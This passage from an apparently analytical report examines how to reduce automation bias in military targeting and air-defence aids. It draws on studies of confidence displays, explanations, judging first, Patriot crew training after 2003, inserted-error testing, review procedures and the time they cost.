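An average reliability figure also doesn't help users judge a particular case. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested an alternative with 30 instructor pilots, who flew simulated approaches with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and were readier to reverse a response that was not working. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) argues that users of current AI also need to readjust their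 trust when a system's performance changes or other sources contradict the system.

But a confidence figure can also lead people to accept a bad answer. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, gave 41 people an imperfect aid for detecting targets and found them more willing to follow it when it was presented as a highly confident expert. That is sensible if high confidence usually means a correct answer, but a vision model may give a wrong answer with high confidence when shown a kind of decoy absent from its training data.

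Keeping confidence figures accurate takes staff time. To check that labels marked "90 per cent" are right 90 per cent of the time, give or take three percentage points, reviewers would have to establish the correct answer for roughly 380 of them. At half an hour each, that would take 190 hours, and they would have to repeat the work for other kinds of object and other terrain.

Some aids are too unreliable for any display to make them useful. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) cites research by Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder which found that people can manage imperfect automation if they know where its faults lie, but that an aid less than 75 per cent reliable is worse than none. Maven's 60 per cent in earlier tests would fall below that threshold. The threshold may not apply exactly outside the laboratory,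 but it is a reason to compare analysts' performance with and without a tool before training them to work around its faults.

Little of this research involved intelligence analysts. One exception, which Hutchins and colleagues cite, is Tolcott and Marvin's 1988 study of US Army analysts. In that study, displays that explicitly showed the uncertainty about enemy positions reduced the analysts' tendency to favour evidence for what they already believed.

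### Explanations and judging first

Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that an AI's explanations improved the joint accuracy of person and machine no more than a plain confidence figure did. Participants judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions, helped by an AI about as accurate as they were. The explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

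An explanation of this kind usually gives only the evidence for the machine's answer. The TADMUS evidence panel also showed the evidence against it, which might make it more effective, but nobody measured the panel's effect separately. Analysts could still ask for both. If the software labels a vehicle a "missile transporter", for example, it could show that the length and number of axles match, but also that the vehicle visits the port every Thursday and has a hatch on top like a milk tanker's.

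Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to commit to an answer first, some had to wait for the advice, and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a procurement office that chose software by user satisfaction might reject the safer version.

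The West Point cadets also judged first, and few of them followed bad advice, though that experiment had no group that saw the advice first. But people who have already committed to an answer may reject good advice, as the students did when they bet on their own answers. A unit could reduce this risk by getting another image when the analyst and the machine disagree, instead of automatically accepting either answer.

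If writing down a first judgment takes 30 seconds, doing so for all 590 alerts from the port detector would add only about five hours of work. The software would also have to hide the box and label until the analyst had recorded that judgment.

### Patriot crews after 2003

The drills that Patriot crews practised before 2003 suited the job badly, according to Hawley and colleagues. Soldiers can learn to set up a launcher by repetition because the steps are fixed, but an air battle has no fixed sequence. A trainee could pass a test on every separate task and still be "clueless" about how to fight an air battle. The researchers recommended confusing scenarios under close supervision, with an instructor who explains afterwards why each decision was good or bad.

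They also warned that simply adding the false missile track of 2003 to the syllabus would be a poor substitute. Crews would learn to recognise that fault as one more drill, but the next fault would probably look different.

According to Hawley, the Army added oversight of firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught Patriot crews to question the system's classification of a track. Hawley thinks the Army's most important change was to accept that Patriot can be wrong. But the Army did not lengthen the training much, and routine postings still moved people out of the crews before they became proficient.

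The closest thing to a measured effect comes from later tests of Patriot software, and it is discouraging. Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when crews faced unexpected events they had not trained for. That pattern is what one would expect from the warning about drills. Hawley gives no error rates from before and after the changes, so the errors may have become rarer.

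In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019), 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators ranked eight problems by how much harm they could do to a mission. They ranked poor understanding of how the system works first and automation bias second to last. Automation bias is not necessarily a minor problem, because people who have it may not notice it. The technical specialists, who probably knew the system best, ranked automation bias higher than other soldiers did. Drzymala and colleagues propose seven training measures but did not test them.

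The expertise Hawley wants takes a long time to develop. In 2006 an American officer could qualify to control a Patriot battery's fire after about eight months. An Israeli officer needed at least 31 months, and an American civilian air traffic controller needed 28 to 40, including supervised work on the job. Hawley and colleagues didn't compare errors, so they can't show that the longer training reduced them.

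The cost of longer preparation depends largely on how long officers stay with Patriot. If an officer stays for three years, eight months of preparation leaves 28 months as a qualified controller, while 31 months of preparation leaves only five. With the longer preparation, the Army would have to train more than five times as many officers to fill the same posts. If officers stayed for six years, it would need only about 1.6 times as many. Changing how long officers are posted could therefore matter as much as changing the course.

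### Practice with deliberate failures

Trainees can also learn about a machine's failures by experiencing them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) taught 24 people to run a simulated plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some of them saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training, while the others only heard that it could. The first group later checked more of the underlying data before accepting a diagnosis, though still not all of it.

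Warning people about automation bias may prevent only some of the errors it causes. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that training with such warnings reduced errors of commission in a simulated flight task but not errors of omission. This makes sense, since people have no alert to question when the automation misses a problem.

Airports go further and test their staff during real work. Software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. An intelligence unit could similarly insert wrong labels into its reviewers' work. Adding twelve to the port detector's queue would take 36 minutes of review time, at three minutes each. A reviewer who stops 80 per cent of errors would catch nine or ten, and one who stops 20 per cent would catch two or three. Within days the unit would have an estimate of how many errors its reviewers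 catch, which accident investigators have never been able to establish. It would need a reliable way to remove the wrong labels afterwards, since a missed one must never reach a target list.

### Procedures

Inquiries recommend procedures more readily than any other remedy, but researchers have tested them the least. The table gives the evidence for four procedures, with invented workloads to show roughly how much extra work each might require.

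| Procedure | Evidence | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| A second reviewer who has not seen the first verdict | Tested in part: pooling separate diagnoses worked in medicine | 29.5 hours to repeat a three-minute review of 590 alerts |
| An expiry date on every target entry | Recommended only | 2,500 hours a year to recheck 10,000 entries every two years, at half an hour each |
| A record of where each fact came from | Recommended only | One hour for a folder with 30 facts, at two minutes each |
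| Authority for anyone involved to stop a strike | Recommended only; training in mutual support had a weak effect in TADMUS | Little staff time, but some missed targets |

Adding a second person does not always help. In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, pairs followed wrong advice and missed unannounced faults as often as people working alone. Patriot commanders introduced a "second look" in 2003, but it failed within days because one order was misunderstood.

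An expiry date would work only if an expired entry came off the target list until somebody renewed it. Otherwise commanders could override it, as they reportedly did with age warnings before Minab. Spending half an hour on each entry would take fewer than two full-time analysts, but a thorough four-hour review would take about 12, which may be why old entries stay as they are. Recording sources takes the least work when the software does it as each fact arrives, and may be impossible years later.

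If anyone can stop a strike, people will also stop some valid ones by mistake. If ten people each wrongly object to one valid strike in a hundred, together they will halt almost a tenth of valid strikes. When the target is a warehouse, this only delays the strike while someone checks, but a mobile missile launcher may be lost in that time.

Requiring people to justify their performance is an inexpensive remedy with experimental support. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some participants that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and those participants made fewer errors with an automated aid. Commanders who set a daily quota of targets hold their officers accountable for the number of targets they produce instead.

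### The objection from speed

All these remedies take time, and armed forces bought the automation largely to save time. A commander could fairly object that a careful review gives the advantage back to the enemy, and that people on the commander's own side may die during the delay.

In air defence, the objection is often right. According to Hawley, Patriot units needed Air Force approval after the second fratricide, which often could not come fast enough to stop a ballistic missile, and this restriction was still in force in 2017. Hawley also accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who trust the system too little. The remedies that suit these crews are those that take time before an engagement, such as better training and displays.

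Most target development is different, because a check can take half an hour without slowing the campaign if enough people work in parallel. At the later pace of the Iran campaign, about 330 targets a day, an independent half-hour check of each would have taken 165 hours of work a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Even when the work can't run in parallel, a check can take less time than the software saves. If software produces a plan in one minute instead of 19, adding a ten-minute review still leaves the process eight minutes faster.

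This reply depends on having the 21 people, who would need access to other evidence and the skill to interpret it. Shanahan already found such people scarce in 2017. For fixed targets, then, careful review mainly requires a larger trained staff, which a military has to build up before a war.

### What the rules require

Current rules call for human judgment without specifying how much checking it involves. US Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, operator training, and senior review of certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It governs weapons, so it largely excludes software that only recommends targets. The Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched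 the same year and more than 50 states have endorsed, also covers such software. Its non-binding measures include training users to understand a system's limits and to reduce automation bias. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit any lawful use, which restricts the conditions a supplier can impose but sets no standard for review. None of these documents sets a minimum time for a decision or requires the reviewer to see evidence from outside the machine. Air defence had long operated under a similarly general rule of "positive human control", and Hawley observed that officials considered little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" enough to meet it.
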